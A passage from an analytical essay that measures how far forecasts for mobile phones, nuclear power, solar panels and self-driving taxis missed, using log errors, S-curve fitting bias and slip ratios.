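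The projection might instead have been for phones sold in 2000. If owners kept each phone for five years, annual sales of 207,399 would mean about a million phones in use, which is still 20 to 35 times too low. The forecast isn't good under any of these readings, but under the fairer ones the error is much smaller than a factor of 525.

Motorola hoped to sell these phones, which would have pushed the number up. Past subscriber numbers would have been a poor guide, because a shortage of radio channels had always held them down. American Heritage's *Cell phone revolution* describes waiting lists wherever AT&T offered its first car phone service, which began in St. Louis in 1946 with six channels. At the end of 1983, New York City had 12 channels, about 630 subscribers and at least 2,000 people waiting, according to the Fortune article *Mobile phones* (Leinster, 1984). Cellular systems removed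 this limit by dividing a city into small areas and reusing the same channels across the city.

### Forecasts made after cellular service began

In August 1984, cellular systems were running in eight metropolitan areas, including New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Leinster forecast that those areas would have nearly a million subscribers by 1990 even if prices did not fall, though he thought they probably would. By the industry's count, the whole country had about 5.3 million subscribers at the end of 1990. If the eight areas had between a quarter and a third of them, that was 1.3 to 1.8 million subscribers, and the log error is between −0.1 and −0.25. The forecast held up well, since Leinster meant it as a low estimate.

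He had two advantages over Motorola. His forecast covered six years rather than twenty, and he could already see people buying phones. Hundreds of people in New York had lined up for them when service started there in June.

In January 1991, twenty years after its consultants had found no market for mobile phones, AT&T announced a survey in which more than half of American households were interested in some kind of pocket phone service (AT&T 1991). The question assumed that such services had already been widely available for ten years. The survey measured interest among households rather than purchases by consumers, but the result was of the same order as the 40% of consumers who had mobile phones in 2000.

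### The McKinsey story

A better-known forecast has a much weaker source. The story is that the consulting firm McKinsey told AT&T to expect only 900,000 mobile phones by 2000, and that AT&T then lost interest. Noam dates the study to 1981 and says the figure was for the whole world, while WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* dates the study to 1980 and says the figure was for the United States. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* (2024), from the newsletter So What?, also gives the figure as worldwide but dates the forecast to the early 1980s. It adds McKinsey's supposed reasons: bulky handsets, poor batteries, patchy coverage and high costs.

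None of the three sources gives the study's title. Noam gives no reference for the story and, in the same paragraph, repeats Thomas Watson's "five computers" as a genuine quotation. The newsletter credits only "McKinsey website". It compares the forecast with the number of new subscribers in 1999, which suggests the story was circulating by about then, nearly twenty years after the supposed study.

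The American version is at least plausible. Scaling Motorola's forecast for ten markets up to the whole country gives between 650,000 and 1.2 million phones, so 900,000 would have been an ordinary estimate at the time. Its log error would be −2.1, about the same as Motorola's. The worldwide version would have a log error of about −3 if Noam is right that the world had almost a billion mobile phones in 2000. Because the two versions give such different errors and the study itself has not been found, the story should not count as a separate case.

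The claim that the forecast drove AT&T out of the business is also doubtful. At the time, AT&T was losing its local telephone companies under a 1982 settlement with the government, and by 1984 regional companies such as Nynex and Ameritech were running cellular systems. The breakup would have left AT&T with a smaller part in mobile service regardless of McKinsey's forecast.

### Price, size and coverage

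AT&T's engineers wrote down much of what they expected of the Picturephone. Motorola's assumptions are harder to recover, but its projection was only two to four phones per thousand people in the ten markets, a plausible figure for expensive business equipment. The Electronic Business article also predicted that car phones would make up most of the market, though it said pocket phones could become important if they worked indoors.

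| Forecast | Price | Size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T on Picturephones, for 1975 and 1980 | Would fall as electronics improved | A desk set was small enough | Would soon link many cities |
| Motorola on mobile phones, for 2000 | Probably too high for most people | Probably a car phone | Ten large markets |
| Fortune on mobile phones, for 1990 | Would stay at 1984 levels, as a cautious case | Mostly car phones | The eight areas that had service |

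The assumption about the Picturephone's coverage was the first to fail. In 1970, AT&T advertised that service would soon reach Washington and Chicago, but Bell Labs had designed the Picturephone for companies with offices in several cities, and they could not use it to call from one city to another. The assumption about price also failed, since AT&T had to offer a 50% discount to get even 166 sets into Chicago. The set's awkward size mattered less because its users were sitting at desks.

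The price and size of mobile phones fell far more than Motorola had allowed for in its forecast. In 1984 a car phone cost about $2,500 with installation, and the only portable cost more than $4,000. Customers in Chicago also paid $22 a month and 22 to 38 cents a minute. At the time, Cooper expected portables to cost $1,000 within five years. The Los Angeles Times credits better chips and competition between carriers for the lower prices and smaller handsets that followed. Adoption surged around 1998, when AT&T, which had returned to the mobile business, began counting local, long-distance and roaming calls against one monthly allowance. Someone checking Motorola's forecast in the mid-1990s would have found a much smaller error.

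Mobile phones did not need a critical mass of users. The first person in Chicago to buy one could call every ordinary telephone in the country, because the network that Bell and Vail had planned already existed. If the price was a little too high for most people one year, the phone sold slowly and the company could lower the price the next. Picturephone users could make video calls only to other Picturephones, so the high price also kept away the people its first customers might have called.

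AT&T had counted on better chips too. Molnar wrote in 1969 that integrated circuits would help make the Picturephone cheaper, and he hoped that sending only the parts of the picture that changed would cut transmission costs. Both ideas were sound, but AT&T needed them to work within about five years to reach its 1975 target. Motorola's projection allowed twenty years for prices to fall and still came to fewer than one phone per two hundred people.

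## Nuclear power and solar panels

AT&T and Motorola left only a handful of forecasts for their telephones, but official bodies have forecast nuclear power and solar panels every year or two, which shows how their errors changed over time. Forecasters measure capacity, the most power that plants can produce at once, in gigawatts (GW). A large reactor provides about one gigawatt. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) counts as a creator because it developed and promoted civilian reactors. In the early 1970s it forecast roughly ten times as much American nuclear capacity for 2000 as the country actually had. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, is an outside expert on solar panels, and some of its projections were ten times too low.

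### Nuclear forecasts for 1980 and 2000

In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) expected the United States to have 40 GW of nuclear capacity by 1980. It raised that forecast to 60–90 GW in 1964, 80–110 GW in 1966, and 120–170 GW in 1967, according to Resources' *Atomic Power Plants*. Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* reports that American forecasts for 1980 peaked at 151 GW in 1971 and had fallen to 102 GW by 1974. Actual capacity in 1980 was about 52 GW. The 1962 forecast was a little too low, with a log error of −0.11, while the AEC's "most likely" figure from 1967, about 150 GW, was nearly three times the actual capacity.

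The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had reason to raise its forecasts, because utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. In 1972 it forecast 825 to 1,500 GW for 2000, according to Gielecki and Hewlett in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. Its December 1974 range was 850 to 1,400 GW. The United States had 98 GW in 2000, a log error of +0.9 to +1.2. *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy*, by Marvel and May, gives the forecast as 1,200 GW and credits it to the Energy Information Administration. That agency was created in 1977, so the figure probably came from the AEC.

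The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology, overestimated the world's nuclear capacity in much the same way. Goodman and Krymm's article for the agency gave 3,600 GW as the most likely figure for 2000 and 5,300 GW as the maximum. According to Live Science's *Nuclear Power Has Bright Future*, the world had only 370 GW at the end of 2006, so the "most likely" figure was almost ten times too high even six years later.

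The IAEA's projection of 3,600 GW did not look reckless in 1975, because world capacity had grown thirteenfold in the previous ten years, or about 29% a year, and reaching 3,600 GW required only 16% a year. The IAEA had forecast a marked slowdown, but growth slowed far more than it expected. It lowered its projections repeatedly during the 1980s, as a chart in IAEA (1989) shows. More recently, Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections* reports that the agency has raised its projections for 2050 five years in a row, although capacity at the end of 2024 was 377 GW, barely more than in 2006.

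### "Too cheap to meter"

Critics of nuclear power often quote a more extravagant prediction. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told a meeting of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". The industry's defenders reply that he meant fusion, which the AEC was then researching in secret, not the fission that powers ordinary reactors. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, made this case in 1980, citing Strauss's son, former AEC staff and a biographer.

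The evidence that Strauss meant fission is much stronger than the evidence that he meant fusion. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), searched Strauss's papers for signs that he meant fusion and found none. In the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*, Wellock points out that the speech and the staff's suggestions for it were about fission. A few days after the speech, radio interviewers asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, and he repeated the prediction. When he could finally talk about fusion in public, in August 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

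But Strauss had told his audience that he was speaking for himself and that a government body should not make predictions. Power companies disliked the phrase. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Strauss's remark was also about price, and he gave no date more specific than his children's lifetime, so it is weak evidence of how many reactors anyone expected, and the AEC's tables are much better.

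### Demand, cost and public consent

American electricity demand grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 and by 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982. Most utilities in the early 1970s extended the earlier trend, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Demand would have grown nearly sevenfold between 1972 and 2000 at 7.1% a year, but only doubled at 2.6%. That difference alone makes a forecast more than three times too high, which is about half of the AEC's error on a log scale. The other half came from nuclear power's share of the electricity supply, which also fell far short of the forecast.

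Cost was one reason for nuclear power's small share. After inflation, reactors due for completion in the 1980s cost more than five times as much as those completed in 1971, while the cost of coal plants roughly tripled. In 1967, Resources had warned that there was too little experience to confirm the projected costs, and that manufacturers seemed to be selling early plants below cost. General Electric had already stopped offering complete plants at a fixed price. After the oil shock of 1973–74, however, Goodman and Krymm calculated that fuel savings would make up for a reactor's higher construction cost within three or four years.

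The IAEA forecasters Goodman and Krymm listed licensing and public attitudes among several constraints that nobody could yet quantify, but their maximum case assumed that all constraints specific to nuclear power would disappear within ten years. Gielecki and Hewlett found in 1994 that people sometimes supported nuclear power in the abstract, but few would accept a new plant nearby. The United States also had no permanent site for its nuclear waste. In 1989 Californian voters closed the Rancho Seco plant, partly because it ran poorly.

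The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 came too late to explain most of the error. American utilities placed their last order of the period in 1978, and they never completed any of the reactors they had ordered after 1973. Even before the accident, the government expected only 340 GW by 2000, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress. All the reactors ever ordered totaled 246 GW, less than a third of the AEC's low estimate for 2000, and by 1984 utilities had cancelled about 110 GW of that.

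The AEC's role as promoter does not explain all of its error. Energy forecasters of the time made part of the same error whether or not they had reactors to promote. Marvel and May show that several models from the early 1970s also greatly overestimated total American energy use in 2000. The only forecast that came close was meant to show that a future powered by renewables was possible.

### The IEA's solar outlooks

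The IEA's main publication is the yearly *World Energy Outlook*. Its 2002 to 2010 editions projected that the world would add 1 to 5 GW of solar capacity in 2015, but it added 50 GW, according to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017). The 2010 edition projected a total of 180 GW by 2024. The world reached that total in January 2015, according to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. The actual total for 2024 was 1,852 GW, according to data in *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis. In 2017, the world added 97 GW. The main scenario of the 2018 edition projected that yearly additions would decline steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

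| Edition | Projection | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 to 2010 | 1 to 5 GW added in 2015 | 50 GW | −1.7 to −1.0 |
| 2010 | 180 GW in total by 2024 | 1,852 GW | −1.0 |
| 2018 | Less than about 100 GW added in 2025 | 664 GW | −0.8 or worse |

The last outcome comes from SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026), which also reports that the world total passed 3,000 GW in early 2026. Other counts for 2025 are slightly lower, such as the 647 GW in PV Tech's *Global solar PV installations reached 647GW in 2025*.

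Unearthed belongs to Greenpeace, and the Energy Watch Group also criticizes the IEA, so both had reason to choose unflattering comparisons. But the pattern doesn't depend on these two sources. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a chart of successive outlooks in which the IEA raises its starting point every year to match the latest installations, then draws a nearly flat line.

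The IEA regularly replies that its scenarios show what would follow from governments' stated policies and are not forecasts, so they will be too low if governments do more. In the main scenario of 2018, governments keep their existing policies and renew them when they expire. The IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* defends the scenario's numbers on the grounds that the policy goals of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India together required only about 70 GW of new solar capacity a year. It also notes that wind installations had fallen for two years in a row even though wind power was getting cheaper.

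This is a fair reason not to treat a scenario as a statement of what the IEA believed, but it doesn't explain why the scenarios underestimated solar for so long. Koomey finds them contradictory because, if policy had caused the past growth, keeping the same policies should have kept solar growing. Forecasters who didn't assume that policies would stay the same also underestimated solar. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to level off at 120 to 125 GW through 2024, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. Installations reached 595 GW in 2024, so the forecast had a log error of about −0.7.

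The IEA also calculated in its article that if solar additions kept growing by 27% a year, they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030. It presented those figures as a reason to doubt that the growth would last. Installations in 2020 were lower, at about 135 GW, but the same trend gives 656 GW for 2025, within about 1% of SolarPower Europe's count. The close match may be partly luck. Growth slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026), and SolarPower Europe expects 864 GW in 2030, well under half of what the trend implies.

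### The solar industry's own forecasts

SolarPower Europe is a trade association for the solar industry, so its forecasts represent the creators in this comparison. In May 2025 it predicted 655 GW of global solar additions for that year, according to S&P Global's *Global solar additions to stall in 2026 on policy, market uncertainty*. The outcome was 664 GW, a log error of −0.01. A third of the year was already over, so this forecast was much easier than Wood Mackenzie's five-year one, and its accuracy isn't evidence that the industry understood its own growth better than outsiders did.

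Solar trade bodies have recently been willing to predict bad news. SolarPower Europe now expects installations to fall by 8% in 2026, the first decline in more than twenty years. In 2025 it had predicted a rise of 1%. The China Photovoltaic Industry Association expects China to install between 180 and 240 GW in 2026, down from 315 GW the year before. These forecasts show no obvious bias towards hype. A fair comparison of creators' forecasts with the IEA's would need manufacturers' forecasts for ten or fifteen years ahead.

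### Why S-curves fitted to early data level off too soon

Early figures leave the saturation level K of an S-curve uncertain. Rearranging the logistic formula shows why:

ln(N / (K − N)) = r(t − t₀)

If a forecaster has the right K, the left-hand side plotted against time is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate r. A standard method tries many values of K and keeps the one that brings the data closest to a straight line. But while N (here users or gigawatts) is much smaller than K, K − N is almost equal to K, so the left-hand side is almost ln N − ln K. Changing K then moves every point up or down by about the same amount, which a different midpoint t₀ can offset. Early data therefore give a good estimate of r but not of K or t₀.

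Here are two invented curves. Curve A has K = 1,000, r = 0.300 and its midpoint in year 20. Curve B has K = 400, r = 0.307 and its midpoint in year 16.6.

| Year | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| 8 | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| 10 | 47.4 | 46.6 |
| 20 | 500 | 296 |
| 30 | 953 | 394 |

The curves stay within 2% of each other for the first ten years. The two counts of solar installations in 2025, 664 and 647 GW, differ by more than that, so nobody could tell from such data whether the technology was heading for 400 or 1,000.

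Given this ambiguity, early fits come out too low more often than too high. Wagenvoort tested this by simulating 10,000 technologies with a known saturation level, adding random noise and fitting curves to the early part. When a technology had reached 5% of its true saturation level, the median estimate of that level was about 0.4 of the correct value, and the estimated midpoint was about three years too early. The estimates stayed too low until 30–40% of the curve was visible. A second common method, which fits the curve directly to the raw numbers, had a better median of 0.7, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true level.

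Wagenvoort found the same bias with several kinds of noise and with an asymmetric S-curve, and concluded that it comes from the curve's shape and the missing later data. The thesis offers this as a statistical explanation of Amara's law, because the fitted curves are slightly too high in the near term and far too low later.

A forecaster can try to correct the bias by simulating it and then scaling K up. Wagenvoort's correction works well in simulations and gives about 9,000 GW of solar capacity by 2030. Reaching that would mean adding roughly 1,200 GW a year, nearly twice the 2025 record. SolarPower Europe expects 6,600 GW by then. The real solar data are about five times noisier than the main simulations, and Wagenvoort warns that the method becomes less reliable in such conditions, so it may have overcorrected.

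The bias also doesn't explain all the errors in energy forecasts. The IEA based its solar scenarios on policies and costs, not on a fitted logistic curve. In 1975, nuclear power had about a quarter of its present capacity, so a logistic curve fitted then would tend to come out too low, but the official forecasts were ten times too high.

### Expert judgement and cost trends

Much of the disagreement about solar was really about its price. An experience curve is a trend model in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles:

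C = C₀ (x / x₀)^(−b)

In the equation C = C₀(x/x₀)^(−b), C₀ is the cost when cumulative production is x₀, and C is the cost when it reaches x. Each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 1 − 2^(−b). Solar panel costs have historically fallen 20–25% per doubling, so b is between about 0.32 and 0.42. Koomey used this relationship to question the IEA's projections of flat annual solar installations. The world had about 400 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2017. Adding 100 GW a year for twenty years would have brought the total to 2,400 GW, about 2.6 doublings, and cut the cost roughly in half. Annual installations would probably have risen as panels became cheaper.

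Trend models called experience curves also predicted the costs of energy technologies more accurately than experts did when Meng and colleagues (2021) compared the two, according to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. The same article describes a better use of experts. Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked them how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation needed customising, then used past technologies to convert the answers into rates of cost decline. When they checked the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, their projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

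*Clean technology cost projections* notes that many published projections remain too pessimistic about the cost of solar panels and batteries. Some modellers have even assumed a minimum price. Wagenvoort cites a review by Krey and colleagues, which found that nearly all the major climate-policy models put the cost of a solar plant in 2050 at about €1 per watt or more. The average cost was already €0.995 per watt in 2019.

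Experience curves also need care. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen, shows that reasonable versions of the model can give very different forecasts even with the same learning rate. For example, one version might count production worldwide and another country by country. Reactors are even harder to forecast this way, because their real cost rose as utilities built more of them. Applying solar's 20% cost reduction per doubling to nuclear power in 1970 would have made the AEC's error worse.

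Costs also complicate the contrast between the two agencies. Reactors became far more expensive than forecasters expected, and solar panels became far cheaper. Someone with no stake in either technology who assumed that costs would stay about the same would have forecast too many reactors and too few solar panels.

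## Self-driving cars

The companies that forecast the spread of self-driving cars already had cars that drove themselves, while forecasters of nuclear and solar power had to guess what reactors and panels would cost. By August 2012, Google's test cars had covered about 300,000 miles under computer control, with an employee ready to take over. In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google prototype with no steering wheel. But the public could not hail a car with nobody at the wheel until October 2020, and then only in the suburbs of Phoenix.

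### Five forecasts and their outcomes

In 2016, Google's project became Waymo, a separate company under the same parent, Alphabet. Its rivals included Tesla, Ford and Cruise, a start-up that General Motors had bought. All of them gave dates for self-driving taxis, or robotaxis.

| Who and when | What they said | Deadline | At the deadline | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | You can "count on one hand" the years until "ordinary people can experience this" | September 2017 | Volunteers in Phoenix rode with a Waymo employee at the wheel | Waymo gives more than 500,000 driverless rides a week |
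| Ford, August 2016 | It intended to have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in high-volume commercial service | End of 2021 | Some Lyft rides in Miami, with safety drivers | No robotaxi service |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Large-scale commercial launch in dense cities | End of 2019 | No public service | No robotaxi service |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for "about a million trips in a typical day" | About the end of 2022 | Hundreds of cars and roughly 10,000 rides a week | About 4,000 cars and more than 70,000 rides a day |
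| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | "Next year for sure", there would be "over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | None | About 1,300 |

Ford's date was a target, since the company was stating what it intended to do. Waymo's 20,000 was the maximum in a supply deal, although two months later the company also agreed to buy up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. Musk was clearly making a forecast when he told investors he was very confident of having robotaxis in 2020, with regulators' approval in at least some places. He also had a reason to sound confident, because within two weeks Tesla announced a sale of shares and bonds that raised more than $2 billion.

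Waymo's forecast of a million trips a day equals seven million a week. In May 2023, some months after the deadline, Waymo was giving a little over 10,000 a week, so the log error is about +2.8. That overshoot is similar in size to those of AT&T's Picturephone forecasts. The log error of Musk's forecast is undefined at its deadline because the outcome was zero. Measured against today's fleet, it is about +2.9.

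Ford and General Motors both abandoned self-driving projects. Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted in April 2019 that the industry had overestimated how soon self-driving cars would arrive, and in October 2022 Ford closed Argo AI, the company developing its system. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, postponed the launch of its robotaxi service in July 2019 and began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

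### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

Waymo says it provides more than half a million rides a week (Nusca, *What California regulators want from Waymo*, 2026). The best independent figures come from California, where companies must report their rides to the state. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). That was a record, and 50% more than a year earlier. But it was only about 8% above the previous weekly peak, in April, and the third quarter as a whole was 3% below the second.

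Waymo's target is a million rides a week by the end of 2026. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reported more than 400,000 in February. The company now gives about 500,000, a gain of roughly 100,000 in nine months, and would have to add nearly 500,000 more in the last six weeks of the year. It will almost certainly miss. If it ends the year near its current level, the log error will be about +0.3, far smaller than the error in its 2018 plan. Like Fortune's forecast for mobile phones in 1984, the target had the advantages of a short horizon and a service already running.

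Waymo has also fallen behind on new cities. In February, when it served six metropolitan areas, it said that new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo. By November it had 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). (Hong's count of 15 cities treats some neighbouring cities separately.) If expanding into a city means carrying passengers there, Waymo had completed about a third of its plan. It is also expanding its existing areas, and added nearly 250 square miles to five of them within about a week in October, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

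Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller. It started in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each with a human supervisor. The fleet now has more than 1,300 vehicles, according to a partly crowd-sourced count in Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Some are Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. Cybercabs carry passengers only in Austin and Dallas and are due to start in Miami on 10 December. Tesla had 1,107 of them registered in Texas in late November, but riders had logged only 518 (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*).

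Tesla's mileage is harder to interpret because the company did not say whether the 10 million autonomous miles it announced on 2 December included miles with a supervisor on board. Its last clear figure for unsupervised driving, from early September, was just over a million miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026).

### Why demonstrations took so long to become a service

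A demonstration shows that a car can handle the situations it meets that day. Suppose that once every 50,000 miles, on average, a car meets a situation it cannot handle. A 20-mile demonstration would have a 0.04% chance of including one. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate they would have met about 670. Engineers cannot list all such situations in advance, and each is too rare for a few test cars to meet often.

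Waymo's driverless cars still have trouble with roadworks. Three recently entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November. It had already restricted them after similar incidents in May, and the changes Waymo made did not fix the problem. The cars also still need remote staff, who helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, about once every 200 miles.

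Even a car that can cope with nearly everything has to be shown to be safe, and this takes an enormous number of miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how many in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If fatal crashes happen at a rate λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that a car's rate is below λ, a company has to drive far enough without a death for that chance to fall to 5%:

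n = −ln(0.05) / λ

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe, a test fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

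Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles on public roads, so in 2018 it could not have shown that its cars killed fewer people than human drivers. By June 2026 it had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Less serious crashes are more common, so their rates can be compared sooner. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars have 82% fewer crashes that injure someone than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that cause serious injury or death. Tesla's first million unsupervised miles provide almost no evidence about its death rate, since human drivers would average about a hundredth of a death over that distance.

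Regulators give permission place by place and can withdraw it, so good statistics do not guarantee that self-driving cars can operate everywhere. In August 2026 California let Waymo offer rides in Sacramento, San Diego and more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles (Sinkewicz, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, 2026). Waymo had final approval for San Diego by 21 August (Aere, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*, 2026). It launched there on 1 September and opened the service to everyone on 14 October (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). These last steps took only two months, but they follow closed-course trials and phased road tests. Texas and Florida have fewer restrictions, and most of Tesla's robotaxis are there.

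Even with permission to operate in a city, a robotaxi company needs cars. Uber can sign up drivers who already own vehicles, but Waymo has to provide vehicles fitted with sensors, then charge, clean and repair them. For years it relied on modified Jaguars. It is now adding a cheaper model, the Ojai, but had only around 300 in service in August, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026). The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Those figures cover other businesses too, but they suggest that robotaxis are not yet paying for their own expansion.

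Musk's plan would have avoided the cost of building a fleet, because Tesla's customers had already bought the cars and he expected a software update to turn them into robotaxis. But Tesla still had to make the software handle rare situations and prove that it was safe, and an update would have sent any remaining fault to a million cars at once.

The size of the fleet also limits the number of rides. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). At half a million rides a week, each car gives about 18 rides a day. At that rate, a million rides a week would take 8,000 cars, the number Waymo reportedly wants by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The 2018 plan assumed 50 rides per car per day. At the current rate, even its full fleet of 20,000 would have fallen far short of a million trips a day.

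But more cars may not bring proportionally more rides. Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) lists more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. Combined with the state's ride count, that makes about 24 rides per car per day in California, and roughly half as many elsewhere. The share of miles that California's cars drove without a rider also rose, from 41.1% in the second quarter to 47.9% in the third. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that cars may have been preparing for service in new areas, or that the freeway pause may have left them in the wrong places. The ride data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Fleet size explained slow growth well while cars were scarce, but it explains less of what happened in the summer of 2026.

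### How late the forecasts were

The slip ratio compares how long people actually waited with how long they were told to wait:

slip ratio = actual wait / promised wait

The slip ratio is the actual wait divided by the promised wait, so 1 means on time and 2 means twice as long as promised. Brin spoke on 25 September 2012 and allowed five years. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix on 8 October 2020, just over eight years later, which gives a slip ratio of 8.0 / 5.0 = 1.6.

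That result depends on what Brin meant by "experience". Waymo's volunteers were riding by April 2017, so if a ride with an employee at the wheel counts, he was right five months before his deadline. But he was talking about cars that would help people who cannot drive, and a car that needs a driver offers them little more than a taxi does.

If a predicted event has not happened yet, we can calculate only a minimum ratio of actual to predicted time. Musk predicted a million robotaxis within about 1.7 years, and they have not arrived after 7.6 years, so his ratio is at least 4.5.

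| Forecast | Promised wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin: ordinary people can ride | 5.0 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| Waymo: 20,000 cars | 4.8 | 8.7 so far | At least 1.8 |
| Ford: high-volume service | 5.4 | 10.3 so far | At least 1.9 |
| General Motors: large-scale launch | 2.1 | 9.0 so far | At least 4.3 |
| Musk: a million robotaxis | 1.7 | 7.6 so far | At least 4.5 |

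The two shortest promises have the highest ratios, partly because a given delay produces a higher ratio when the promised time is short. General Motors would have a ratio of 2.2 if Cruise's first paid driverless rides counted as the launch. Ford and General Motors have also left the business, so their minimum ratios will rise every year regardless of how fast the technology improves. Waymo's ratio is more informative because the company now plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. If it succeeds, it will reach the fleet size in its 2018 plan about five years late, with a slip ratio of about 2.

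### Wrong about the technology, or only about the date?

At the 2019 event, Musk conceded that he was sometimes late but said that he got things done. If the same is true of self-driving cars, the founders were right about the technology and only misjudged the timing. But they may have overestimated what the technology could do, in which case robotaxis will remain a costly service in selected places.

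Brin's forecast fits the more charitable interpretation. He expected ordinary people to ride in self-driving cars, and they now take hundreds of thousands of rides a week. Ford and General Motors correctly predicted that such a service would exist, but they wrongly expected to run it themselves.

Musk was also wrong about the hardware. He said that Teslas already on the road had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves, but in January 2025 he admitted that Tesla would have to replace the computers in older cars whose owners had paid for self-driving. Reaching the million robotaxis he predicted is now one of the conditions of the pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved in November 2025, which gives him about ten years. To get there within five, Tesla would have to nearly quadruple its robotaxi fleet every year.

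The two readings imply different outcomes for Waymo by the end of 2031. If its founders were wrong only about the date, Waymo should get its 20,000 cars by about 2028, return to freeways for good and need less remote help per mile. Rides should also keep growing quickly. At the 50% a year that California recorded in September, Waymo would be giving nearly 4 million rides a week by the end of 2031. At that rate it would not reach a million a day until about 2033, which would give the 2018 plan a slip ratio of 3.2.

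If the creators were wrong about the technology, growth should level off in the next few years at perhaps one or two million rides a week. New kinds of rare situations would keep leading to new restrictions, and Alphabet might stop funding the losses, as General Motors did. Some of the latest evidence supports this. In California, the cars stopped for remote help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters, and the state has now restricted freeway driving twice for much the same fault. But reported collisions there fell from 291 to 201 even though the cars drove 18% more miles.

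A timing error seems the better explanation for missed forecasts about self-driving taxis in cities that a company has prepared for. Waymo has grown from roughly 10,000 rides a week to more than 500,000 in three and a half years, which would be unlikely if the technology did not work. There is much less evidence that privately owned cars will be able to drive themselves anywhere. In 2016 Steven Shladover, an engineer at Berkeley, predicted that such cars would not arrive until about 2075, and it is too early to know whether he was too pessimistic.

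Other sceptics have already been proved wrong. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task computers would struggle with. Google's cars were making such turns within about six years. Levy and Murnane had assumed that programmers would need to write down the rules a driver follows, but engineers increasingly got computers to learn from examples.

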